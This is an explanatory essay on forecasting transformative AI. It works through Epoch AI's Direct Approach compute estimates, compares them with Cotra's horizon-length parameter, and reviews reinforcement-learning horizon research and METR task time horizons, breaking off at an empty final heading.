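The scaling law gives the loss for any number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. Since training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, a developer with a fixed budget *C* can afford a larger model only by training it on less text. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other would make no difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra line by line, and the condition it leads to is

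$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with *C* = 6*ND* gives the best model size and amount of data:

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If we put these back into the scaling law, both reducible terms fall at the same rate as compute grows:

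$$L - E = \left(A\,G^{-\alpha} + B\,G^{\beta}\right)\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. *G* is then 1.34, the two terms in the first bracket are 367 and 446, and the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Taking the 6 out of the second bracket multiplies the sum by about 1.32, so

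$$L - E \approx \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}$$

(Two misprints could confuse anyone who repeats the calculation. The page for Epoch AI's interactive model gives *A* as 306, which would cut the compute estimates by more than half. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula for *G* leaves out the exponent 1/(*α* + *β*). This hardly affects the result, because the loss changes very little near the best split between parameters and data.)

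Setting this equal to the permitted loss and solving for *C* gives

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070}{\ln 10} \times \frac{k}{s}\right)^{6.5}$$

where 6.5 is 1/0.154. Doubling the required text length therefore multiplies the compute by about 90, and a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much. The power is this high because halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as much data, or about 91 times the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k-performance linear, but this is true only of the line on their graph, where both axes are logarithmic.

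### Where the default values come from

Epoch AI based *k* on the length of a scientific paper. A study of 120 million papers found that the average length in 2014 was 8.4 pages. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens.

By default, however, the model replaces the 5,600 figure with a lognormal distribution based on estimates that Barnett and Besiroglu collected from Epoch's staff. They averaged the estimates with an arithmetic or a geometric mean, depending on which seemed more appropriate. The distribution has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens and a median of about 21,000, nearly four times the length of an average paper. Only about a quarter of the probability lies below the length of one paper, so the staff evidently thought that passing for an expert over a single paper would probably not be enough.

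The slowdown factor also comes from a staff poll. Its median is 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of about 290. Epoch AI called it perhaps the most subjective parameter, since there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognize a model's text.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett suggested that readers form their own opinion of *s* by considering how long a text Chinchilla can write while reasoning coherently. Someone who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post should put *s* at 10 or more but below 50, which the formula above converts to a range of about 90 to 470 tokens. This method substitutes the length at which the model stops making sense for the length at which a judge could detect it. The two are the same only if a competent model must also be indistinguishable from an expert, which Barnett denied.

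### Two worked cases

Take *s* = 53 and a required length of one average paper:

$$L - E = \frac{53 \times 2.303}{5{,}600} \approx 0.0218$$

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070}{0.0218}\right)^{1/0.154} \approx 3 \times 10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}$$

With the polled median for *k* instead:

$$L - E = \frac{53 \times 2.303}{21{,}000} \approx 0.0058$$

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070}{0.0058}\right)^{1/0.154} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{34}\ \text{FLOP}$$

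The longer text is 3.75 times as long as the paper-length text, and its compute estimate is about 5,000 times as large. An ideal judge would need about 106 tokens to identify the model in the paper-length case and about 400 in the longer case.

These figures are sensitive even to rounding. If we use 0.1535 instead of 0.154, they become 3.6 × 10^30 and 2.0 × 10^34. We can check the paper-length figure by working forward from the scaling law. With 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP, the optimal model has about 3.8 × 10^13 parameters and trains on about 1.6 × 10^16 tokens. Limited model size then adds 0.0098 to the reducible loss and limited data adds 0.0119, for a total of the required 0.022. Such a model would have more than 500 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and need about 11,000 times as much text. Convergence Analysis asked whether a shortage of data would prevent such scaling.

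The compute estimate also depends on how confident the judge must be. Barnett and Besiroglu's graph uses 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and their formula allows for the judge stopping at the wrong answer one time in ten. The average total at stopping is then 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76, instead of 2.30. The judge therefore needs less text and is harder to satisfy, so the model has to reach a lower loss, and the compute estimate rises almost sixfold.

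The guess about human judges has a much larger effect. With an ideal judge, a model would need about 5 × 10^41 FLOP to pass the judge's test over the length of a paper, so assuming *s* = 53 lowers the estimate by eleven orders of magnitude. Liu chose *s* = 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, and estimated that the model would need about two billion times as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly 4 × 10^34 FLOP. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, that much compute would cost 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. But this cost assumes no improvement in hardware or algorithms, and developers have improved both rapidly.

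### How much depends on the fitted scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and refitted the same formula. Barnett was a co-author, so both creators of the Direct Approach helped correct its main input. The team found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse.

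*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to results for C4, a different collection of web text, with *α* and *β* constrained to be equal. The table shows the results of all three fits for the two cases above.

| Fit | *α* | *β* | Power of *k*/*s* | Compute for *k* = 5,600 (FLOP) | Compute for *k* = 21,000 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 3 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
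| Corrected, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 | 4 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^31 |
| C4 web text, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 5.7 | 4 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^31 |

The corrected fit lowers both estimates by about two orders of magnitude, and the C4 fit agrees with it closely. *Now this is forecasting* reports that the median requirement fell by the same amount, from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, when Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into Epoch's original notebook. Both medians are higher than the corresponding figures in the table, possibly because the notebook uses different settings from the interactive model. The 6.5th power and the higher estimates describe the Direct Approach as Epoch published it, but the corrected constants better show what the method implies.

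The correction also raised *E* from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That standard error is larger than the reducible loss permitted in either case, so a developer could not subtract *E* from a model's measured loss to check whether the model had reached the target. The developer would have to rely on the formula or test the model on real judges.

These estimates require the formula to hold far beyond the experiments behind it. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a billionth of the original estimate for one paper. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the original data to test how well the formula predicts larger models' loss from that of smaller ones. The formula fits the full set of results well, but its predictions get much worse as the gap in compute widens. The original experiments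 also used internet text, and models may improve at a different rate on scientific writing.

### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Epoch AI describes the compute estimate as a soft upper bound. Imitation is only one way to get expert ability, so the group was reasonably confident that, for any given values of *k*, *s* and the scaling constants, transformative AI would not need more compute than the method indicates. Convergence Analysis adds that AI might also transform society by some route other than scientific research. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, remained dominant. It later shifted its distribution downward to allow for this possible overestimate.

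The bound is soft because it is only as reliable as its inputs. If a model can pass for an expert over 5,600 tokens without having an expert's ability, the true compute requirement could exceed 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A large slowdown factor makes this more likely. It lowers the estimate by allowing flaws that human judges overlook, and some of those flaws could still make the model worse at research.

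## Do the two lengths measure the same thing?

*H* and *k* are both amounts of data needed to choose between two hypotheses with a given confidence. *H* is the amount needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse, and *k* is the amount needed to tell whether a human or the model wrote the text.

The same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose a program wins half its games, and its developer makes a change that will either raise the share to 55% or lower it to 45%. If the change helped, each game adds on average

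$$0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.020$$

to the total in Wald's test, and the developer reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about 115 games. In the paper-length case of the Direct Approach, the ideal judge gets almost the same evidence from each token, 0.022, and needs about 106 tokens.

A smaller change takes much longer to detect. If it moves the share of wins by only one percentage point, the developer needs about 2,900 games. The definition of *H* does not specify the size of the change, so *H* has no exact value until somebody chooses one. Calculating *k* requires no such choice, because the human's and the model's probabilities determine how far apart the two hypotheses are.

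In practice, Cotra set such noise aside and estimated *H* from how long feedback takes to arrive. The required text length does not depend on delay, because each token gives the judge some evidence immediately. The text has to be long only because each token gives so little. Weak evidence and late evidence often occur separately. A weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained, but may need hundreds of days to show that a new method is slightly better. An engineer may wait decades to learn whether a bridge lasts, but a single collapse is then conclusive evidence that it did not.

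### A cost and a standard

A longer *H* increases the compute needed for every training example, so *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* treats it as a multiplier in the scaling law. *k* sets a standard that the finished model has to meet, and it doesn't add to the compute needed for any one example.

For a developer, a longer *H* is therefore a disadvantage because feedback is harder to get, while a longer k-performance means a better model. Finding a quicker source of feedback shortens *H* and saves compute, but it cannot shorten the required text length. That length falls only if forecasters decide that a lower standard would be enough.

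Biological Anchors assumes that a model of about brain size will be good enough once it has trained on enough examples, and no step of its calculation tests how well the model performs. The Direct Approach uses a judge for that test, but its scaling law includes only the numbers of parameters and tokens, so it has no term for delayed feedback.

In both methods, a forecaster's opinion about the difficulty of the task enters the calculation through the length. Readers of Cotra's report disagreed about whether a horizon belongs to a task or to a training run. One argued that it had to belong to the task, because otherwise the formula would give the same date for a document summarizer and a personal assistant if both started from the same training on text. In the Direct Approach, *k* distinguishes between such tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu marked the lengths of a tweet, a short blog post, a scientific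 manuscript and a book on their graph, and the compute requirement rises from each to the next. Both lengths were hard to estimate because nobody knows how difficult a transformative task is for a neural network.

### The Direct Approach as a short-horizon bet

One way Cotra suggests to shorten a horizon, training a model to imitate experts, closely resembles the Direct Approach. More than two years before Barnett and Besiroglu, she suggested training a model to behave in ways that are hard to distinguish from transcripts of human experts at work.

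She also included a kind of judge, called a discriminator, which is a model that learns to predict how far an action departs from what a human would do in the same situation. If recognizing expert behavior takes far fewer parameters than producing it, developers could train a small discriminator on a few transcripts and then use it to assess a large model's attempts as often as they liked. But her discriminator helps train the model, while Barnett and Besiroglu's judge sets the standard for the finished product.

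Her customer service example follows the same plan. Developers first train a model on general internet text, then train it to predict what representatives said in recorded calls, and finally improve it with ratings from overseers and customers.

The Direct Approach relies on next-token prediction, so its horizon in Cotra's sense stays at about one token whatever the value of *k*. If the required text length rises from 5,600 tokens to 21,000, the model still gets feedback after every token. The extra compute is used for about 50 times as many parameters and about 110 times as much training text.

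GPT-3 gets feedback on every token in its training text, so counting a whole passage as one example would ignore nearly all of that feedback. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, on which the Direct Approach depends, also counts tokens. If passages were counted instead, *H* would be about equal to *k*, because a model that writes whole papers would need examples at least as long as a paper. GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which is about eleven minutes of reading, so its 300 billion training tokens would make up about 150 million such passages.

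The objection is partly right about skills that matter only over long stretches of text. Cotra pointed out that a language model has to learn grammar and common phrases, but also has to learn to keep a character's name and description the same throughout a novel. She expected such models to make more mistakes in the logic of a long story than in grammar. A model gets feedback on consistency only at the few tokens that depend on much earlier text, so the horizon for that skill is long even if the average horizon is close to one token. A judge also has to read a lot of text to notice that a character's eye color has changed. The faults that take longest to correct in training may therefore be the ones that can be seen only in a long text. The Direct Approach does not treat these faults separately, because its scaling law predicts only the average loss over all tokens.

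In Cotra's terms, the Direct Approach assumes short horizons, to which she gave 20% of her probability. Its estimate is an upper bound, which holds only if next-token prediction can produce the necessary abilities. Anyone who believes that a model needs months of experience per example to become a good learner has reason to doubt that it can.

Training can require a lot of compute even when the horizon is short. With a required length of 21,000 tokens, the Direct Approach estimates 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 1,500 times Cotra's median for short horizons. Her figure is for a model of roughly brain size, while the Direct Approach assumes the developer must keep enlarging the model until the judge can no longer tell its text from human text within the required length.

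### Turning tokens into seconds

Comparing the two lengths as numbers requires converting tokens into subjective seconds, and the result depends on whose activity is timed. Cotra put a good typing speed at slightly more than one word a second. For research, the table uses an illustrative figure of three months of full-time work per paper.

| What one times | 5,600 tokens (an average paper) | 21,000 tokens (median of Epoch's staff poll) |
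|---|---|---|
| Reading, at three tokens a second | 31 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Typing, at one word a second | 1.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Research, at three months a paper | 520 hours | 1,950 hours |

The same paper falls in Cotra's medium range if measured by how long it takes to read, but in her long range if measured by how long the research took. Uncertainty about reading speed also matters. Cotra also gave an average speed of four words a second, at which an average paper takes 17.5 minutes to read, barely longer than the upper limit of her short range.

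*H* should be reading time if the model learns by predicting existing papers and gets feedback at the end of each one, and research time if it has to do the research itself before finding out whether the paper was any good. METR's task time horizon would also use research time, because it counts human labor. Research time could still overstate the horizon because, as Cotra noted, a model may only have to act at the start, after which developers can wait for the consequences without running it. A model doing chemistry, for instance, would not have to run during a reaction, and she expected the environment to take much less compute to run than the model.

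None of these times is part of the definition of *k*. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed the judge unlimited time and any helpful tools, and counted only the tokens. A judge who spends a week checking a proof has read the same amount of text as one who skims it in a minute. The judge could also try to run software, since they included whether code compiles among the ways a model's work should resemble a human's.

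The required length can also be longer than a single product. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere gives an example of a sufficient standard: a judge needs several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist. The median of 21,000 tokens is close to this, at nearly four average papers. *Now this is forecasting* likewise suggests that one might want the model to pass the test across a larger body of literature.

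### Short texts that take long to produce

A reader of Barnett's post doubted that the final paper's length was the right one to use. An equation that correctly describes part of nature is usually very short, but finding it requires keeping many things in mind, so the horizon needed to produce it could be much longer than the equation.

The length of a text can be a very poor guide to how hard it is to produce. Newton's law of gravitation takes about a dozen tokens to write down, but Newton took years to find it. Nobody would use the formula on so short a text, but with *k* = 12 and a slowdown factor of 53, the permitted reducible loss is 10.2. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a reducible loss of only about 9.1, so it would meet the formula's standard for matching Newton.

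Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* partly avoids this problem by defining *k* as the length over which the most complex reasoning in a task emerges. For a law of physics, that would include the derivation and perhaps the failed attempts. But the same argument applies to papers, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. If a scientist spent the 520 hours in the table thinking in words at conversational speed, about 2.5 words a second, the full record would run to about six million tokens. With that as the required length, the original constants imply about 10^50 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above Barnett's hard upper bound. Entering the same 520 hours as *H* in Cotra's formula gives about 10^37 FLOP.

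One can defend the shorter length by giving the judge tools. A physicist could reject a wrong law at once by comparing it with measurements, so the text would not need to include the model's reasoning. But a dozen tokens would then carry far more evidence than a dozen tokens of ordinary prose, and the average loss from a scaling law would no longer show how much text this judge needs. *k* would still work as a standard for the model, but the calculation that converts it into compute would be weaker.

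### Putting the text length into Cotra's formula

At three tokens a second, 21,000 tokens take 7,000 seconds to read. Entering this as *H* in Cotra's formula, with her central values for everything else, gives

$$10^{16} \times 7{,}000 \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{34}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The Direct Approach gives 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP for the same text, only a factor of three lower. One calculation starts from the brain and the other from the statistics of language, so the similar results may seem to confirm both.

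The agreement depends on the choice of text length. For one average paper, Cotra's formula gives 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP and the Direct Approach gives 3 × 10^30, which is 4,000 times less. Compute rises much faster with *k* than with *H*, so the two results must coincide at some length. With these constants, that length is roughly 26,000 tokens, which happens to be near the median of the staff poll. With the corrected scaling constants from 2024, the Direct Approach's result for 21,000 tokens falls to 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and the two estimates differ by a factor of about 750.

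The opposite assumption about *H* produces an equally good match. If *H* is one token, or a third of a second, Cotra's formula gives 2.2 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the Direct Approach's original figure of 3 × 10^30 for one average paper. If the first match were evidence that *H* equals the reading time of the text, the second would be equally good evidence that *H* equals the reading time of one token.

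The two calculations also describe different training runs. Cotra's brain-sized model has 3 × 10^14 parameters and learns from 650 trillion texts of 21,000 tokens each, with one piece of feedback per text. The model in the Direct Approach has about five times as many parameters and trains on about a ninth as many tokens. It gets feedback on every token, so it receives about 2,400 times as many pieces of feedback. The compute totals are close because the larger model and the smaller amount of text nearly offset each other.

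Finally, Cotra's formula has no counterpart to the Direct Approach's slowdown factor, which is how many times as much text human judges need as the ideal judge. Lowering that factor from 53 to 10 raises the Direct Approach's result for 21,000 tokens to about 8 × 10^38 FLOP but doesn't change Cotra's.

The substitution would make sense if developers trained a model by having it write whole texts, and the only feedback was whether a judge took each text for human work. Each text would then be one training example, and its length would set the horizon. Even then, the formula would give the compute needed to train a brain-sized model this way, but it would not show that the trained model could fool the judge.

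Convergence Analysis drew the more modest conclusion that Epoch's and Cotra's forecasts are not vastly different, although their median dates are two decades apart. Defending this view to a reader of *Now this is forecasting*, it called it noteworthy that two such different approaches both put transformative AI within the next few decades. But the approaches differ mainly in how they estimate the compute requirement, and Epoch AI described Cotra's forecast as the work most similar to its own. Both also extend scaling laws over many orders of magnitude, as Barnett acknowledged. When affordable compute grows quickly, the date depends only weakly on the requirement. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in Cotra's forecast, a requirement a thousand times larger delays transformative AI by just over five years, or by three years at tenfold growth.

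## Does training cost really rise in proportion to the horizon?

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) directly tested Cotra's assumption that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, *H*. It found that training compute has a fixed part as well as a part that grows with *H*.

### A fixed cost and a proportional one

The researchers trained programs on three video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labeling handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Because game scores do not rise smoothly with training, they rated each program by the least compute a model of any size would need to reach the same score. Measured this way, performance followed a power law in model size and amount of experience, much as it does for language models. But a model of a given size needed about 2,000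 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. Different horizons could explain this, and so could many other differences between the two tasks.

To isolate the horizon, the researchers varied it within the digit task. The program receives a random digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers changed only how many later rewards counted toward each guess during training. At a horizon of *h* = 1, only the guess's own reward counted. At *h* = 256, a discounted sum of roughly the next 256 rewards counted too. Guesses don't affect later digits, so these extra rewards add only noise.

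Each later reward counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* = (*h* − 1)/(*h* + 1). The variance of the added noise, as a multiple of the variance of a single reward, is then

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

This is zero at *h* = 1, about 3.5 at *h* = 16 and 63.5 at *h* = 256. Training can compensate for noisier feedback by averaging over proportionally more examples before each change to the model. Some noise remains even at *h* = 1, because the digits vary. The number of examples needed should therefore be roughly *a* + *bh*, where *a* and *b* depend on the model and on how accurate it has to be.

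The number of guesses that models needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed such a line. The fit was worse for large models and short horizons, where the number of guesses sometimes fell as the horizon rose, probably because of badly tuned settings. The table uses the researchers' fitted constants to calculate the compute budget for which each model size is the best choice, relative to the budget at *h* = 1.

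| Horizon *h* | If cost were proportional | 100,000 parameters | 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 64 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 128 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 256 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

For the larger model, a horizon 256 times as long requires only about five times as much training. The amount nearly doubles between the last two rows, so it is approaching proportionality there. Extending the line to very long horizons still gives only about a seventieth of the training that strict proportionality would, because the fixed part is so large. Applying the same ratio to Cotra's formula would lower her long-horizon estimates by almost two orders of magnitude. But these figures are rough, since the larger models had not trained for long enough at the longest horizons.

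We also have no reason to expect a real task to have the same ratio. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Their horizon is also narrower than Cotra's *H*, which includes the effects of sparse rewards. In the digit task a reward follows every guess, so the program never has to search for behavior that earns one. Sparse rewards could make long horizons require more training compute than the line predicts, and might change the exponents too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, likewise warns that the noise does not scale by a universal multiplier that depends only on the horizon.

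### Why a task's own horizon overstates the cost

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the more general claim that the compute needed to learn a task is proportional to its horizon times some power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. Learning theory gives this some support, as several results suggest that the number of examples needed should rise in proportion to the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, longer horizons also make feedback noisier, as in the digit task.

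Measurements are less helpful because the published exponents relating data to model size vary widely, from about 0.3 to 1.6 in one reader's summary. The study's author still thought the true exponent was more likely than not 1, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language, and suspected that many of the other experiments were badly tuned. But expert teams ran those experiments, and if they could not measure the exponent reliably, a forecaster has little hope of measuring a task's horizon, which requires equally careful fitting.

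Developers can also train first on a related task with quick feedback (transfer learning), or start with easy versions of the task and gradually make them harder (a curriculum). A language model gets feedback on every token during pretraining, the long first phase of next-token prediction, and only later on whole answers. The study suggests applying the hypothesis to each phase separately and adding up the compute, but it does not test this.

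It is hard to know how to divide a task. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback in far less time than months or years, but nobody knows which parts can be learned quickly or how much each part matters. The author tentatively concluded that refining Cotra's broad distribution was not worth the effort and that short horizons perhaps deserved more weight.

### What happens as episodes get longer

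Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models on much longer episodes. The model writes out its reasoning or takes a series of actions, and often receives a reward only at the end.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Predicting the next token in a text supplies at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. A reward for success or failure supplies at most one bit for the whole episode. That is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token for an episode of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth for an episode of a million. This limit is inversely proportional to the length of the episode, which leads to the same proportionality as in Cotra's formula.

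Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Developers can also give partial credit for an attempt.

Later that month, Ord estimated from OpenAI's graphs in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that raising reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold improves performance about as much as letting the model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Low information per token cannot explain this by itself, because a constant penalty would multiply the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor. Longer episodes could explain part of it. If episodes get longer in proportion to the number already completed, 100 times as much compute is enough for only ten times as many episodes.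 In the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), each training step took more compute as the model's answers grew longer.

Training cost can also rise much faster than the horizon. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and earns a reward only if every step is right. It succeeds about once in 32 attempts at a five-step task, but once in 33,000 attempts at a 15-step task. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) illustrates the problem with Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. As the minimum rose, rewards became rarer and the training program had less information to learn from. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical rules that differed only in how many actions they required, and found that greater length alone made training severely unstable.

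Curricula can avoid much of this extra training. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school math problems into chains in which each problem used the previous answer, and rewarded a small model only for the final answer. Training only on five-problem chains, or on a random mixture of lengths, did not improve the model's accuracy on long chains. When the researchers started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains and from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains. They also showed mathematically that such a curriculum can exponentially reduce the number of attempts needed.

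Developers now use similar methods for longer tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training a research agent with a small limit on rounds of searches and other actions, then raising the limit to 75 as the agent improves. Early in training, extra rounds mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. *KLong* (2026) combines training on pieces of long tasks with time limits that increase in stages. Another method is to give more feedback during each attempt. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), this made about 95% of attempts usable for training, compared with 0.2% when the only reward came at the end.

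It is less clear how well training on short tasks carries over to long ones. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shorter versions of a task did better on longer versions. But in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model that had learned to complete every four-step task completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. The model also had to track more intermediate results in the longer tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

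The math chains support the same conclusion. Before training, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Keeping track of earlier answers therefore seems to be a separate skill that single problems do not teach. Together these results favor Cotra's compromise view, in which skills learned on short tasks transfer imperfectly to longer ones, but they do not show how many long examples a transformative model would need.

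Longer episodes can also bring benefits that a multiplier on cost leaves out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how success on math problems rises with training compute *C*. They fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where *R*₀ is the initial success rate, *A* the rate that training eventually approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> the compute that achieves half the gain, and *B* the steepness of the rise. Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress, raising *C*<sub>mid</sub> and lowering *B*. But it also raised *A*, so with enough compute the model reached a success rate that the fitted curve for the shorter limit never reaches. A simple multiplier on training compute would raise *C*<sub>mid</sub> and leave *A*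 unchanged. These experiments used math problems answered in one piece, however, and the researchers left tasks with many rounds of action to future work.

### What METR's task time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the human working time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating success to the human working time. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes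 and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlike *H*, this human working time is a poor guide to how long feedback takes. A program that takes a person a day to write, for example, may come with tests that check each function within seconds. The length of the model's own attempt can differ from both *H* and the human working time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

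METR reported that task time horizons grew roughly sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which Cotra wrote in early 2026 after joining METR.

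The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few long tasks. Only 19 of its software tasks take people more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least once. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Models rely heavily on written reasoning to get such results. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The estimate used different tasks from METR's, so the two are not directly comparable.

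The ease of checking a task may matter more than its length. Cotra noted that agents had already done some precisely specified jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. We would expect this if the difficulty of getting feedback limits what models learn, although easy checks also help a trained model correct its mistakes.

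### Have models learned long tasks from short feedback?

Cotra's formula shows why models cannot have learned 12-hour tasks mainly from 12-hour examples. Ord put GPT-4 at about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives about 7 × 10^12 examples. If each example is one token, the total is close to Ord's token count. If each lasts 12 hours, training takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 130,000 times as much as in the one-token case. That would cost about $5 trillion even at ten times the FLOP per dollar that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020.

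The speed of progress is weaker evidence. Affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, has also grown about tenfold a year, so developers could have paid for tenfold longer horizons each year even if cost were strictly proportional. Cotra's original forecast was too late mainly because she estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts the actual rate at 200%. The forecast's lateness therefore doesn't show that she set the horizon too long.

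The main counter-argument is that recent gains have come from reinforcement learning on long episodes. Task time horizons grew faster after developers began using it at scale. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* notes that GPT-5 probably did not have a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero as for pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about equal amounts for each.

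Even an equal split of compute between pretraining and long episodes leaves the average horizon very short. Suppose a model is pretrained on 10^13 tokens and then trained on another 10^13 tokens in episodes of a million tokens each, with the same compute per token. That makes ten million episodes, or one for every million pretraining tokens. Averaged over all the examples, *H* is about two tokens. Long episodes could therefore account for most of the recent gains while the *H* in Cotra's formula remained under a second.

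This could change if further progress required far more long episodes. Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement-learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because the initial amount was so small. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. In the example above, it would raise the average *H* to about half a million tokens, or two days of reading, which is in Cotra's medium range.

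Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap scaling of this kind was nearly over, and *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows no slowdown, but the error bars are so wide that a moderate one would be hard to see. The curriculum experiments suggest that better algorithms could also reduce the number of long episodes needed.

### How Cotra changed her view

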